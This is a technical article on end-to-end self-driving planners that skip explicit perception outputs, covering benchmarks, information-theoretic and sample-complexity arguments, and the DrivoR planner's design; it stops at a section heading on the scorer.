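# End-to-end driving without explicit perception outputs: robustness and safety assessment

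## How self-driving software turns sensor data into a path

End-to-end driving without explicit perception outputs is an approach to self-driving cars in which a neural network turns camera images into a planned path without first listing the objects, lanes and traffic lights around the car. Conventional self-driving software produces such a list, and engineers call its entries perception outputs. A person can read them and check them against the scene. The newer networks must still perceive a lorry or a red light in some form to respond to it, but they don't produce a readable record of what they perceived, so safety assessors lose much of what they are used to inspecting.

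### The modular pipeline

The conventional design splits driving into perception, prediction, planning and control, which engineers build as separate subsystems, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe. It is easiest to follow with one scene in mind: a car is standing still in the lane, 20 m ahead. (The scene comes from a simulator run in Look (2026), *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*.)

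Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the surroundings. For a stationary car ahead, it would output a box with a position, a size, a heading, the class "car" and a speed of zero, along with the lane edges and the state of any traffic light. Prediction adds a forecast for each box, in this case that the car will probably stay where it is for the next few seconds. Planning combines the boxes, forecasts and route into a path, usually a short list of points with a time attached to each. The path might stop behind the car, or go around it if there is room. Control then converts the points into steering and acceleration.

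A single entry in a handover can change the planned path. Look's hand-written planners treat a standing car as an obstacle to steer around, unless its box is centred in the lane and aligned with it, because such a car may only be waiting in traffic. If the software hits the car, an engineer can check the handovers to see whether the car had a box, whether its forecast was right, and whether the planner received both the box and a correct forecast but drove on anyway.

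*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes this ease of debugging as the design's main attraction, but also lists its drawbacks. Developers tune each stage for its own target rather than for the safe and comfortable path that matters to the passenger. They tune a detector, for example, for average precision, a measure of how well its boxes match the true ones. Errors also pass from one stage to the next and can grow, and a later stage cannot recover what an earlier one left out. If the box format has no field for hazard lights, the planner will not receive the information that the standing car's lights are flashing.

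### End-to-end planning, imitation and ego status

An end-to-end planner is a network that learns as a whole to turn sensor data into a path. Chen and colleagues define such systems as "fully differentiable programs", meaning that one can calculate how a small change to any number inside the network would change the error in the final path, and adjust all the numbers together to reduce that error. The parts of the network mostly pass each other vectors of numbers, where the parts of the pipeline passed boxes. Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end system can also have intermediate outputs such as boxes, and many do. A perception-free planner is an end-to-end planner that has no such outputs and learned without perception labels, the annotations of objects and lanes that developers normally use to teach a network to produce them.

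Most of these planners learn by imitation. Developers record an expert, usually a human driver, and train the network to reproduce what the expert did. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs a situation s (the sensor data at one moment) with the expert's action a (a steering command or a path). Training adjusts the network π to minimise the average of ℓ(π(s), a), where ℓ measures the distance between the network's action and the expert's. For the standing car, the recordings contain images of stationary cars and paths that end short of them or bend around them, so nobody has to label the cars in the images.

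Besides images, planners usually receive the ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and similar measurements ("ego" means the car being driven). Datasets differ in what they include in it. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind one of the benchmarks below, includes the navigation goal (left, straight or right), while Waymo's dataset supplies the route command separately and adds the car's positions over the past four seconds. The ego status is useful, but a network can rely on it too heavily. In most recordings, a car that is already braking hard will still be braking half a second later, so the network can copy that braking without using the images.

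### From ALVINN to UniAD

End-to-end driving dates back to 1988, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN steered using camera images and a laser range finder. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), its network had 30 hidden units and took low-resolution images. Nvidia later revived the idea with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to map the image from one forward camera to a steering command, using about 72 hours of driving and only the human driver's steering angle as the training signal. They wanted to avoid having to recognise "specific human-designated features, such as lane markings, guard rails, or other cars". UniAD, which won the best-paper award at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, brought the perception stages back, but inside one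 network that learns perception, prediction and planning together.

UniAD's design matters here because many later planners are compared with it. It has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion and predicting occupancy (which patches of ground other road users will cover). *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that each module is a transformer, a type of network whose parts use a mechanism called attention to weigh information from one another, and that learned vectors called queries carry information between modules. The planner attends to these vectors and outputs six points, half a second apart. A final correction step then pushes the points away from the predicted occupancy. Only this step uses a perception output. UniAD does produce a box for the standing car, which an engineer can print out, but the learned planner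 works from the vectors behind the box, so the plan can be wrong even when the box is right.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the planner sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and compares the planned path with what the human driver did next. The test then moves to another recorded moment, regardless of the plan. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, in a simulator or on a real road, and the next images come from the car's new position.

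Suppose a planner points the car one degree too far to the left. After 20 m, the car is about 35 cm off its line. An open-loop test records a small error and takes the next image from the human driver's line again, so the errors don't accumulate. In a closed loop, the next image comes from 35 cm to the left and at a slight angle. Human drivers rarely leave their line by accident, so the training recordings contain few such views. The planner's next error is therefore likely to be larger, and it starts from where the first one ended. The planner's own errors thus cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training situations and those the planner encounters.

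Bojarski and colleagues warned that a network trained only on human driving will let the car "slowly drift off the road". To teach the network to recover, they mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, treated the images as views from a car that had drifted, and paired them with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. They also built an early closed-loop simulator, which warped recorded video to match wherever the network had steered and reset the car once it was more than a metre off centre. Training of this kind can keep errors from compounding, but only closed-loop testing can show whether the planner recovers.

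Guan and colleagues give further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop tests often give low scores to good alternatives. If the human stopped behind the standing car and the planner goes safely around it, the distance between the two paths is large. These tests also tend to leave out how other drivers would react. Closed-loop scores are also imperfect because they depend on the controller that follows the path and on the realism of the simulator, which has to render views that no camera recorded.

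### The benchmarks and their scores

nuScenes is a dataset of 20-second recordings of real drives, made for perception research, that planning researchers adopted as an open-loop test with two metrics. The L2 error is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead; zero is perfect and there is no upper limit. The collision rate is the percentage of cases in which the car would hit something if it followed the plan.

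Li and Cui (2024) point out in *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the first number is calculated in two ways. UniAD's convention uses the error at the stated time, while that of VAD, a later planner, averages the error over all half-second steps up to that time. If a plan's error grows by 10 cm per step, its error at 3 seconds is 0.60 m by the first method and 0.35 m by the second. UniAD's collision count also leaves out pedestrians. About three quarters of the scenes are straight driving, according to *NAVSIM*, and a planner using only ego status does well on them.

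**NAVSIM** (version 1, 2024) keeps real images but replaces the distance to the human's path with a short simulation. The planner commits to a four-second path, a simulated car follows it on a map seen from above, and all other road users repeat their recorded motion. The result is the PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), which runs from 0 to 1, though papers often print it as 0 to 100:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

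NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that runs into the standing car scores zero. EP is progress relative to a rule-based reference planner, TTC checks the time left before a collision if the car held its speed and heading, and C is comfort. A plan that avoids the car safely and smoothly but makes only 60% of the reference progress scores (3 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.83.

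NAVSIM's ordinary test set, navtest, has about 12,000 scenes. Its developers removed scenes where a car holding its speed and heading would score above 0.8, and scenes where the human driver scored below 0.8. The planner never gets a second image, so the benchmark does not model compounding errors, as *BLUE* (2026), which uses it, notes.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to fix this in **NAVSIM version 2**. Its score, the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), has the same range as the PDMS and adds two multipliers, for driving direction and traffic lights, and terms for lane keeping and a second kind of comfort. It does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

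The difficult set, navhard, has two stages. The first covers 244 real scenes. For the second, the developers rendered 4,164 synthetic views in advance, from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at various distances along the road. The planner has to continue driving from these views, and the views nearest the end of its first-stage path count most. The final score is the product of the two stage scores.

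The two-stage test measures recovery from one displacement, which is less than a full closed-loop test covers but more than version 1 does. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. All 83 planners used true object positions and maps, so this agreement has not yet been shown for planners that use cameras.

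Papers also report EPDMS on navtest, in one stage, but two such figures may not be calculated the same way. *SimScale* (2025) lists the allowance for human violations among the changes specific to navhard, whereas *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) includes it in the general formula.

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, 2024) is a fully closed-loop benchmark. It runs in CARLA, a simulator with game-style graphics, over 220 short routes that cover 44 kinds of situation. The Driving Score (0 to 100) is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. For example, a car that finishes 80% of its route and commits one infraction with a factor of 0.6 scores 48. The Success Rate is the percentage of routes finished in time and without infractions.

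**HUGSIM** is a closed-loop simulator with more realistic images. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) rebuilt real drives with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints, and inserted additional cars. Some stand still, including the car 20 m ahead, and others steer at the ego car. At every time step, the HD-Score multiplies the collision and drivable-area terms by a weighted average of time to collision and comfort. It then averages the results over the run and multiplies by the share of the route completed, giving a score from 0 to 1 (0 to 100 in Look's paper). Look notes that the simulator inserts only cars and that driving in the oncoming lane is not penalised.

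NAVSIM and HUGSIM both need the positions of other road users to compute a score, even if the planner being tested does not use object boxes. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, saw this as an obstacle for rare events, because hazards such as a flock of birds are hard to mark with boxes. Their **Waymo end-to-end dataset** contains 4,021 segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For a chosen moment in a segment, human experts rate three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one must earn more than 6. The rater feedback score depends on how closely the planner's path matches the rated ones, so swerving partly off the road to avoid a falling scooter can count as good driving. The test is still open-loop, so it does not measure what the planner would do after the swerve.

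## What is left out, and the arguments for and against leaving it out

"No explicit perception" can mean four different things, and people who argue over it often have different ones in mind:

1. The planner doesn't read perception outputs when it chooses a path.
2. The network computes no perception outputs while the car is driving.
3. The developers used no perception labels in training.
4. Nobody can recover information about objects from the network.

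Only the last of these would mean that the network doesn't perceive. The others describe how engineers built it and can all be true of a network that perceives quite well.

Developers can also use perception in training and leave it out when the car drives. PARA-Drive, an end-to-end planner from 2024, learns detection, mapping and several other tasks in modules beside the planner, and its developers switch those modules off in the car, according to Li and Cui. It produces no detection boxes on the road, but training it required many labels. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses perception networks only as teachers. The segmentation and detection teachers shape the planner's internal vectors during training, and the developers discard both before the car drives.

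It can be hard to tell whether training used perception labels. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) introduces UAD, a planner that is trained on a simple perception task, predicting whether each wedge-shaped sector around the car contains an object. The labels for this task come from an off-the-shelf detector, which was itself trained on human labels for other kinds of images. The paper's results table lists "None" under annotated tasks, while Li and Cui's table lists UAD as trained with detection.

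Information from perception labels can also reach a planner through the expert it imitates or the grades it is trained on. Li and Cui's own planner, SSR, has no perception labels in its training objective, but in the CARLA simulator it imitates Roach, an automatic driver that learned from a perfect map of the scene, as Chen and colleagues describe. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, a planner whose scorer learns to copy an oracle's grades for safety, comfort and efficiency. Grading safety requires the positions of the other cars, so the grades give DrivoR some of the information that perception labels contain.

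### Why a working planner must carry object information

If a planner drives on in an empty lane but stops in an otherwise identical scene with a car standing 20 m ahead, the network's internal state must differ between the two scenes, because the network computes the path from that state alone. Anyone who can read that difference can tell which scene had the car in it.

SSR shows how this works in a planner that meets the first three claims. Its training objective has two terms: the distance between its path and the expert's, and the distance between the future features it predicts and those it later extracts. It compresses its surroundings into 16 scene tokens and plans its path from those alone. If SSR stops for stationary cars, at least one of the 16 tokens must change when a car is there.

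But that argument guarantees very little information. The tokens might encode that there is a dark shape on the road but not its size, heading or class. Zhang and colleagues found somewhat more information in DrivoR, which has 16 scene tokens of its own. For each of 3,000 scenes that DrivoR had not trained on, they looked up the five scenes with the most similar tokens. They then compared the scenes using a separate network's summary of the detected boxes, the route and the path driven. The average similarity was 0.79, against 0.53 for scenes picked at random, and the driven paths were 4.05 m apart on average instead of 8.31 m. So the tokens reflect the traffic situation to some degree. It is unclear how much they encode about objects, because the summary combines the boxes with the route and path, and tokens that encoded only a slow left turn would also have scored above chance.

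### Where five systems stand

| System | Does the planner read perception outputs? | Does the network compute them while driving? | Did training use perception labels? | Can one recover object information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Only the last correction step, which reads predicted occupancy | Yes | Yes | Yes, it outputs boxes |
| TransFuser | No | Not needed for the path | Yes, for auxiliary perception heads | Yes, through those heads |
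| SSR | No | No | No | Some, if its path responds to objects |
| Tesla | No, by Tesla's account | It can; which ones run in customers' cars is not public | Not public for the current system | Yes, by Tesla's account |
| Waymo | Its decoder receives them together with learned vectors; how far it relies on each is not public | Yes | Details not public; Waymo uses automatic labelling | Yes |

UniAD depends on labels more than its planner's inputs suggest. Its developers train perception alone first and then the whole network, because the second stage converges faster once perception is stable, according to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

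The claims get mixed up in descriptions of TransFuser, which combines camera images with lidar. Zhang and colleagues describe it as planning "without explicit perception stages", while *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) groups it with the perception-based planners. Both descriptions are fair, since the first concerns the planner's inputs and the second concerns what the network learned from.

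The Tesla row is based mostly on talks by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said that the network "no longer is doing explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries, but added that these could be implicit, or trained as auxiliary tasks. He also described the network writing out its reasoning before it acts in difficult situations. In those cases the path may depend on a readable statement about the scene, so even the "No" in the first column is somewhat uncertain.

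Waymo is more open about the general layout. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, their attributes and learned vectors, and a vision-language model that interprets the scene as a whole. A decoder uses both outputs to produce the path and forecasts for other road users. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) labels the sensor-fusion encoder's output "Objects, sensor embeddings".

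### Does a list of outputs throw away what the planner needs?

The usual argument for removing perception outputs is that they lose information. For example, a bounding box may have no field for hazard lights. Li and colleagues start from this premise, as do Li and Cui.

The mathematical form of this is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the sensor data, Z the list of perception outputs that the software computes from X, and Y the right thing to do. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the number of bits by which seeing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. Since Z comes from X and from nothing else,

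I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X),

and the two sides are equal only if Z keeps everything in X that bears on Y. However clever the planner is, it can't recover information that the list has dropped.

Suppose a police officer at a junction with a red light waves the car through half the time and holds it back the other half. Without the image, the right action is uncertain by one bit. If a good observer can read the gesture from the image correctly 95% of the time, the image supplies 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Perception software that has a category for pedestrians but none for gestures outputs a red light and one stationary pedestrian, whichever way the officer is signalling. I(Y;Z) is therefore zero, and a planner that uses only this output will be right at most half the time.

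An engineer could add a field for gestures, but someone always has to think of the field beforehand. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that driving is not a task "where you can just enumerate a set of variables" (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Tesla had the same difficulty when its software still produced explicit lanes, objects and occupied space. Elluswamy (2023), in *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, gave smoke and flying paper as examples. Smoke occupies space and blocks light, but a car can drive through it, and a map of occupied space has no field for that.

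So the premise is true of a planner that reads only a fixed list, but it proves less than it seems to, because the inequality applies to every summary of the sensor data, including a learned one. SSR's 16 tokens come from X alone, so they can't contain more about Y than X does. Elluswamy puts the task at roughly two billion input tokens and two outputs, steering and acceleration. Any such network discards nearly all of its input, so the important question is which part it keeps. A human-designed list keeps what its designers thought of, while learned tokens keep what helped to reduce the training error. If the recordings contain hardly any police officers, training does little to make the network keep their gestures. Li and colleagues, who build perception-free planners themselves, concede that such planners often represent the scene inadequately. Li and Cui blame information loss for the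 weaker results of Li and colleagues' design, which keeps a single vector per camera.

Zhang and colleagues tested a crude, hand-made cut by fading out the parts of the image that showed sky, vegetation and buildings before these entered DrivoR's main layers. The score on navhard fell from 46.3 to 42.9 out of 100. They attribute this to the early layers benefiting from the context of the full image. They then used segmentation labels in training to learn which components of each token were associated with background, and removed only those. DrivoR scored 46.7. That gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the other five planners they tried also improved, the largest gain being about one point. These results support the critics of fixed lists, since only the hand-made cut was harmful. But the learned cut needed perception labels, and the planners did at least as well with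 the background information removed.

The strongest reply to the information-loss argument is that one can keep the list and pass the rich features along with it. If T stands for the learned tokens, then

I(Y;Z,T) ≥ I(Y;T),

because adding an input can't reduce the information available. Waymo's decoder works this way. The police officer's arm can be in T even though Z says only "pedestrian". The data-processing inequality therefore counts against making the list the planner's only input, and not against computing a list.

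The remaining argument for leaving out perception outputs is that producing them takes computing time, and learning to produce them takes up network capacity that could be used for planning. The UAD paper reports that UniAD takes 48 GPU-days to train and runs at 2.1 frames per second. SSR trains in a thirteenth of UniAD's time and runs about eleven times as fast. Much of that gap comes from UniAD's 2022 design, which chains together computationally heavy modules. PARA-Drive avoids some of the computation by keeping the modules that produce these outputs switched off while driving.

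### Errors that pass downstream

In a pipeline, each stage has to settle on one output before the next stage starts. An example in Elluswamy's 2023 talk illustrates the problem, though the talk used it to explain a method for drawing lanes. Suppose the images make it 60% likely that the road ahead has one lane and 40% likely that it has two. Averaging would give a useless answer of one and a half lanes, so the software has to choose. If it chooses one lane, the planner receives only "one lane", without the 40% probability that there are two. A planner that received both probabilities might have kept to the side.

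Engineers can attach probabilities to perception outputs, and many do. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, grants that this is technically possible but thinks it works poorly in practice because perception, prediction and planning depend closely on each other. That seems plausible for a scene with thirty uncertain objects, where the planner would need probabilities for combinations of objects as well as for each one.

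Joint training is the remedy for accumulating errors, but it doesn't require removing the perception outputs. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), the conference version of the UniAD paper, gives accumulating errors as a reason for joint training. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov told a podcaster, as quoted by Understanding AI, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." Removing the outputs also doesn't stop perception errors from affecting the planned path. If a network's scene tokens represent a lorry as a bridge, the path will be wrong for the same reason as in a pipeline, and nobody will be able to spot the mistake by noticing that the lorry has no box.

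In one of Tesla's favourite examples, a car uses an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle. In another, it waits for the last of several chickens to cross the road. Elluswamy uses them to argue that nobody can write down in code how bad a puddle is compared with briefly driving on the wrong side of the road. This is a good reason to learn the planner from human driving instead of programming it, but not a reason to withhold bounding boxes from it. PlanT, for example, which Guan and colleagues mention in their survey, is a learned planner that works from object-level descriptions.

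### The price of labels

Any car with the right logging records its own path automatically, but people have to mark the boxes around objects, usually in three dimensions. The UAD paper argues that the expense of annotation keeps label-dependent planners from learning from the very large datasets that made other kinds of AI model so capable.

Labels also apply only to the recordings they were made for. If a manufacturer moves the cameras or drops the lidar, the old boxes won't match the new car's images, and the labelling has to start again. A perception-free planner also has to learn from the new cameras' images, but it can start as soon as people have driven the new car, without waiting for labels.

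Labelling now costs much less because networks do most of it. By 2023, Tesla was combining video from several trips by its cars past the same place into one three-dimensional reconstruction, then running offline networks on it to mark lanes and traffic lights without human input. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions automatic labelling as a routine step in retraining. UAD's developers used a detector to find objects from typed prompts such as "vehicle" and "barrier". The resulting image regions show an object's direction but not its distance, so UAD works with sectors.

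A planner whose perception is trained on automatic labels inherits whatever the labelling network misses. That network also has a list of categories, so the officer's gesture is still left out. Automatic labels are now so cheap that cost alone is a weak reason to remove explicit perception outputs, at least for a company that already runs a fleet and a labelling system. Cost still matters for a small team with a new sensor arrangement.

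### Outputs that engineers can check

The first version of the UniAD paper, *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes direct planning as "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability", especially for busy city streets. Waymo similarly warns in its 2026 article of "black box failures", where nobody can work out how the system reached a decision. Dolgov called single-network designs "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

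The practical benefit of explicit outputs, Understanding AI explains, is that engineers who know what was in a scene can compare it with the output of Waymo's encoder and count what is missing. They can do this for a million recorded scenes without running the planner. If the encoder misses cyclists at dusk, they know to collect more examples of them. Waymo adds that software can use the explicit objects to check a path while the car is driving.

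This benefit conflicts with the reply about rich features. A list of outputs fully explains a path only if it is the planner's only input, and that design fails with the police officer. Once the planner also receives learned vectors, a correct box doesn't guarantee a correct path, as with UniAD. Engineers can still test the encoder and learn of failures such as missed pedestrians, but a good result no longer shows that the planner used what the encoder found.

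Tesla, for its part, answers that a network can produce outputs for debugging even if the planner never reads them. Such outputs have the same gap between box and path, only wider. (It is worth remembering that each company is defending the design it has already chosen.)

### How many examples does learning from driving take?

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) contains the best-known mathematical argument for keeping the parts separate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. "Semantic abstraction" means splitting the system into modules with a clear meaning, such as one that detects vehicles.

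Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start their argument with a tester who has to find out whether a finished system fails in a share ε of situations or a share 2ε. At the higher rate, the first failure appears after 1/(2ε) situations on average. A tester who looks at far fewer will most likely see no failures in either case, and so can't tell the two apart. Validation therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples. If the limit is one failure in 100 million situations, a system that fails twice as often would go 50 million situations, on average, before its first failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say training probably needs several orders of magnitude more examples than validation, but they prove only the validation claim.

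Modules allow the tester to multiply. For the car to hit a vehicle that it failed to detect, several things have to coincide: the vehicle is in a dangerous position, the camera module misses it, and the radar module misses it too. Call these events z₁ to z_T. If each is nearly independent of the ones before it, the chance of all of them together is at most

cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

where c is a number slightly above 1 that allows for a little dependence. With three events at one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, a probability far too small for anyone to measure directly.

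The tester can use upper bounds instead of exact probabilities. If an event never occurs in m examples, its probability is at most 4·ln(1/δ)/m, with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose a million labelled examples contain no miss by the camera module and none by the radar module. At 95% confidence and with the same c, both modules will miss together less than once in 3.8 billion cases. If an end-to-end planner completes a million examples without a failure, the same formula gives an upper bound on its failure rate of only about one in 83,000.

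This striking difference depends entirely on the assumptions, and the near-independence of the misses is the hardest to defend. Glare or fog can cause two camera-based modules to fail at once. Pairing a camera with radar is better, since radar works in the heavy rain and fog that obscure cameras, as Waymo points out, but a camera-only car doesn't have that option. A tester also can't easily verify c. If each module misses one vehicle in 100,000, independent misses will coincide once in ten billion cases. Confirming that they coincide no more often than that would take about ten billion examples, which is the 1/ε that the modules were supposed to avoid.

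Another assumption is that vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than vehicles in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend it by saying that dangerous vehicles are close and therefore large in the image, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. This is true of ordinary traffic, but it is less convincing for a lorry lying on its side across the lane, which is dangerous and resembles little in the training recordings.

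The last assumption concerns the complete system. Their bound on its failure rate is

P(failure) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure rates) + P(failure, given that every module worked),

provided that all the modules work at least half the time. They take the final term to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it contains. The police officer belongs in it as well. The pedestrian module found a pedestrian, the traffic-light module found a red light, every module worked as specified, and the car did the wrong thing. Whatever the list of outputs leaves out ends up in this term, so the information-loss argument is aimed at exactly the quantity that the proof assumes away. And the proof offers no shortcut for measuring it: that takes on the order of 1/ε examples of the whole system, as it does for an end-to-end planner.

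Multiplying the failure rates of two parts requires only that they rarely fail together, so it can work without bounding boxes. An end-to-end planner and an independent check on its paths, such as Waymo's validation layer, could in principle be those two parts.

Newer theory about language models addresses training, which the 2016 paper left mostly to intuition. It compares a learner that sees every intermediate step of a calculation with one that sees only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates the known result that, for some families of functions, the number of examples needed to learn from final answers grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of functions, a learner that sees every step doesn't need more examples as the number of steps grows. If one thinks of perception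 labels as the intermediate steps and the driven path as the final answer, these results favour training with labels.

Intermediate steps can also be harder to learn than the final answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of functions whose single steps can take arbitrarily many examples to learn, while the final answer takes none, because every function in the family gives the same answer after two steps. Similarly, a planner doesn't need to tell a van from a small lorry if both call for the same path, and training it on labels that separate them makes it learn a distinction it will never use. However, these theorems are about one function applied repeatedly, whereas perception and planning are different functions, so the theorems are only an analogy for driving.

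### What pretraining changes

Developers no longer train end-to-end networks to see and to drive from the same driving data, which was the natural assumption in 2016. In *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe how large language models learn first from a vast amount of general data and then from a much smaller amount of specific feedback. They note that Tesla has indicated it will follow this approach.

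DrivoR does something similar with images. Its encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. DrivoR adapts it to driving with a small set of extra parameters and ten passes over the driving data. The encoder could already distinguish surfaces and shapes before this training, so it mainly had to learn which of those features matter for the path. In the 2016 paper's terms, training chooses from a much smaller set of candidate planners, so it needs fewer examples. The claim that an end-to-end planner needs vastly more training data is therefore much weaker for a pretrained network.

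Perception labels may still be useful when a planner has a pretrained encoder, because general-purpose encoders are not trained specifically for driving. Zhang and colleagues expect such encoders to make better use of limited data, but warn that they also preserve fine detail about sky and buildings, which a planner trained on few demonstrations can come to depend on. If so, labels should still help, and in their experiments they did, modestly. Guidance from detected objects raised the navhard score of DrivoR by 1.4 points and that of Drive-JEPA, which also has a pretrained encoder, by 1.3. Used alone, the same guidance made four planners with an older type of encoder slightly worse, apparently because they have no separate scene tokens for it to act on. Zhang and colleagues trained all versions of each planner on the same recordings, so their results don't show how many hours of driving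 data the labels could replace. Measuring that would require repeating the comparison with a tenth of the recordings, then half, then all of them.

Pretraining does not reduce the 1/ε examples needed to validate a finished system, because that number does not depend on how the system learned. Since 2016, however, some companies have collected examples on that scale. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver, over which a failure that happens once per 100 million miles would be expected about twice. Tesla reports over 10 billion miles, but almost all of them with a human ready to take over, so many failures will have ended in an intervention rather than a crash. The proof applies to one fixed system, so strictly speaking the count returns to zero whenever the company retrains the network, and both companies' totals cover more than one version of the software.

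## How a planner learns to see without perception labels

DrivoR is an easy planner to analyse because it has only three components: an encoder that summarises the camera images, a decoder that proposes paths, and a scorer that ranks them. GGDriver, published in November 2026, learns the same way but changes which parts of the images inform each path. Neither network has to output boxes, lane lines or traffic light states during training.

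### From four images to 64 tokens

According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), DrivoR encodes images from a single moment, taken by four cameras facing front, front left, front right and rear. It therefore can't compare frames to tell whether a car 20 m ahead is moving, and can only use cues visible in a still image, such as brake lights or an open door.

The encoder, DINOv2, cuts each image into about 4,000 small patches and computes a vector for each one. At every layer, attention mixes information between the patches, so the vector for a patch of grey metal can reflect that the metal is part of a car. In DrivoR, Kirby and colleagues add 16 more vectors per camera, called registers. The registers collect information from the patches as they pass through the encoder, and don't correspond to any part of the image. DrivoR then keeps only the registers, so the four cameras together yield 64 scene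 tokens instead of about 16,000 patch vectors.

This compression barely lowers the PDMS on NAVSIM's validation scenes, where Kirby and colleagues ran all their ablations (tests that change one component at a time). The score is 90.0 with 64 tokens and 90.2 with all the patch vectors. Adapting the encoder to driving matters far more, because the score fell to 84.4 when they trained only the registers and left DINOv2 unchanged.

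The registers learn to cover different parts of the scene without being explicitly trained to. Averaged over the validation scenes, the front camera's tokens differ strongly from one another, while nearly all the rear camera's tokens have the same content. In the example images, individual front tokens attend to the vehicle ahead, a traffic light or the edge of the road. This is encouraging, but an attention map only shows where a token gets its information, not whether the token contains the colour of the light or whether the planner uses it.

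### One winner among 64 paths

The path decoder starts from 64 learned vectors and adds the ego status to each. Four layers then update each vector using the other vectors and the scene tokens. Finally, the decoder turns each vector into a candidate path of positions and headings over the next four seconds.

If training pushed all 64 candidates towards what the human driver did, they would end up as near copies of each other. Kirby and colleagues use a winner-take-all loss instead:

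L = minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τ*‖₁

Here τᵢ is the i-th candidate, τ* is the human's path, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Only the closest candidate counts toward the loss, so training adjusts only that one.

Suppose there are three candidates with two points each, given as metres forward and metres to the left. The standing car is 20 m ahead. In one recording, the driver passes it on the left, through (10, 1) after two seconds and (20, 3) after four. In a second, otherwise similar recording, the driver reaches (9, 0) after two seconds and stops behind the car at (14, 0) after four.

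| Candidate | After 2 s | After 4 s | Distance from the driver who passes | Distance from the driver who stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, passes on the left | (10, 0.5) | (19, 2.5) | 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 + 5 + 2.5 = 9 |
| B, stops | (9, 0) | (14.5, 0) | 1 + 1 + 5.5 + 3 = 10.5 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| C, passes on the right | (10, −1) | (20, −3) | 0 + 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 6 + 3 = 11 |

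In the first recording, A has the lower loss, 2, so training moves it a little further left. Training leaves B unchanged, although B is far from what this driver did. In the second recording, B has the lower loss, 0.5. After many such recordings, A has specialised in passing and B in stopping.

A planner with a single path can't specialise like this. If it copies the first driver, its distances from the two drivers are 0 and 11, which average 5.5. A path halfway between the drivers, through (9.5, 0.5) and (17, 1.5), is 5.5 from each, so the average loss is the same and training doesn't favour one path over the other. But the halfway path passes only 1.5 m to the left of the standing car's centre line. Two cars 1.8 m wide need at least 1.8 m between their centre lines to pass, so the planner's car would clip the standing car's corner.

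DrivoR's PDMS is 80.1 with one candidate, 87.6 with eight and 90.0 with 64. Going to 128 brings nothing more.

The weakness of this loss is that it doesn't correct candidate C as long as another candidate is closer to the human's path. Neither recording provides any feedback on C, even if the space to the right of the standing car is a pavement full of people. The planner therefore depends on the scorer to reject C.

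### What the scorer learns

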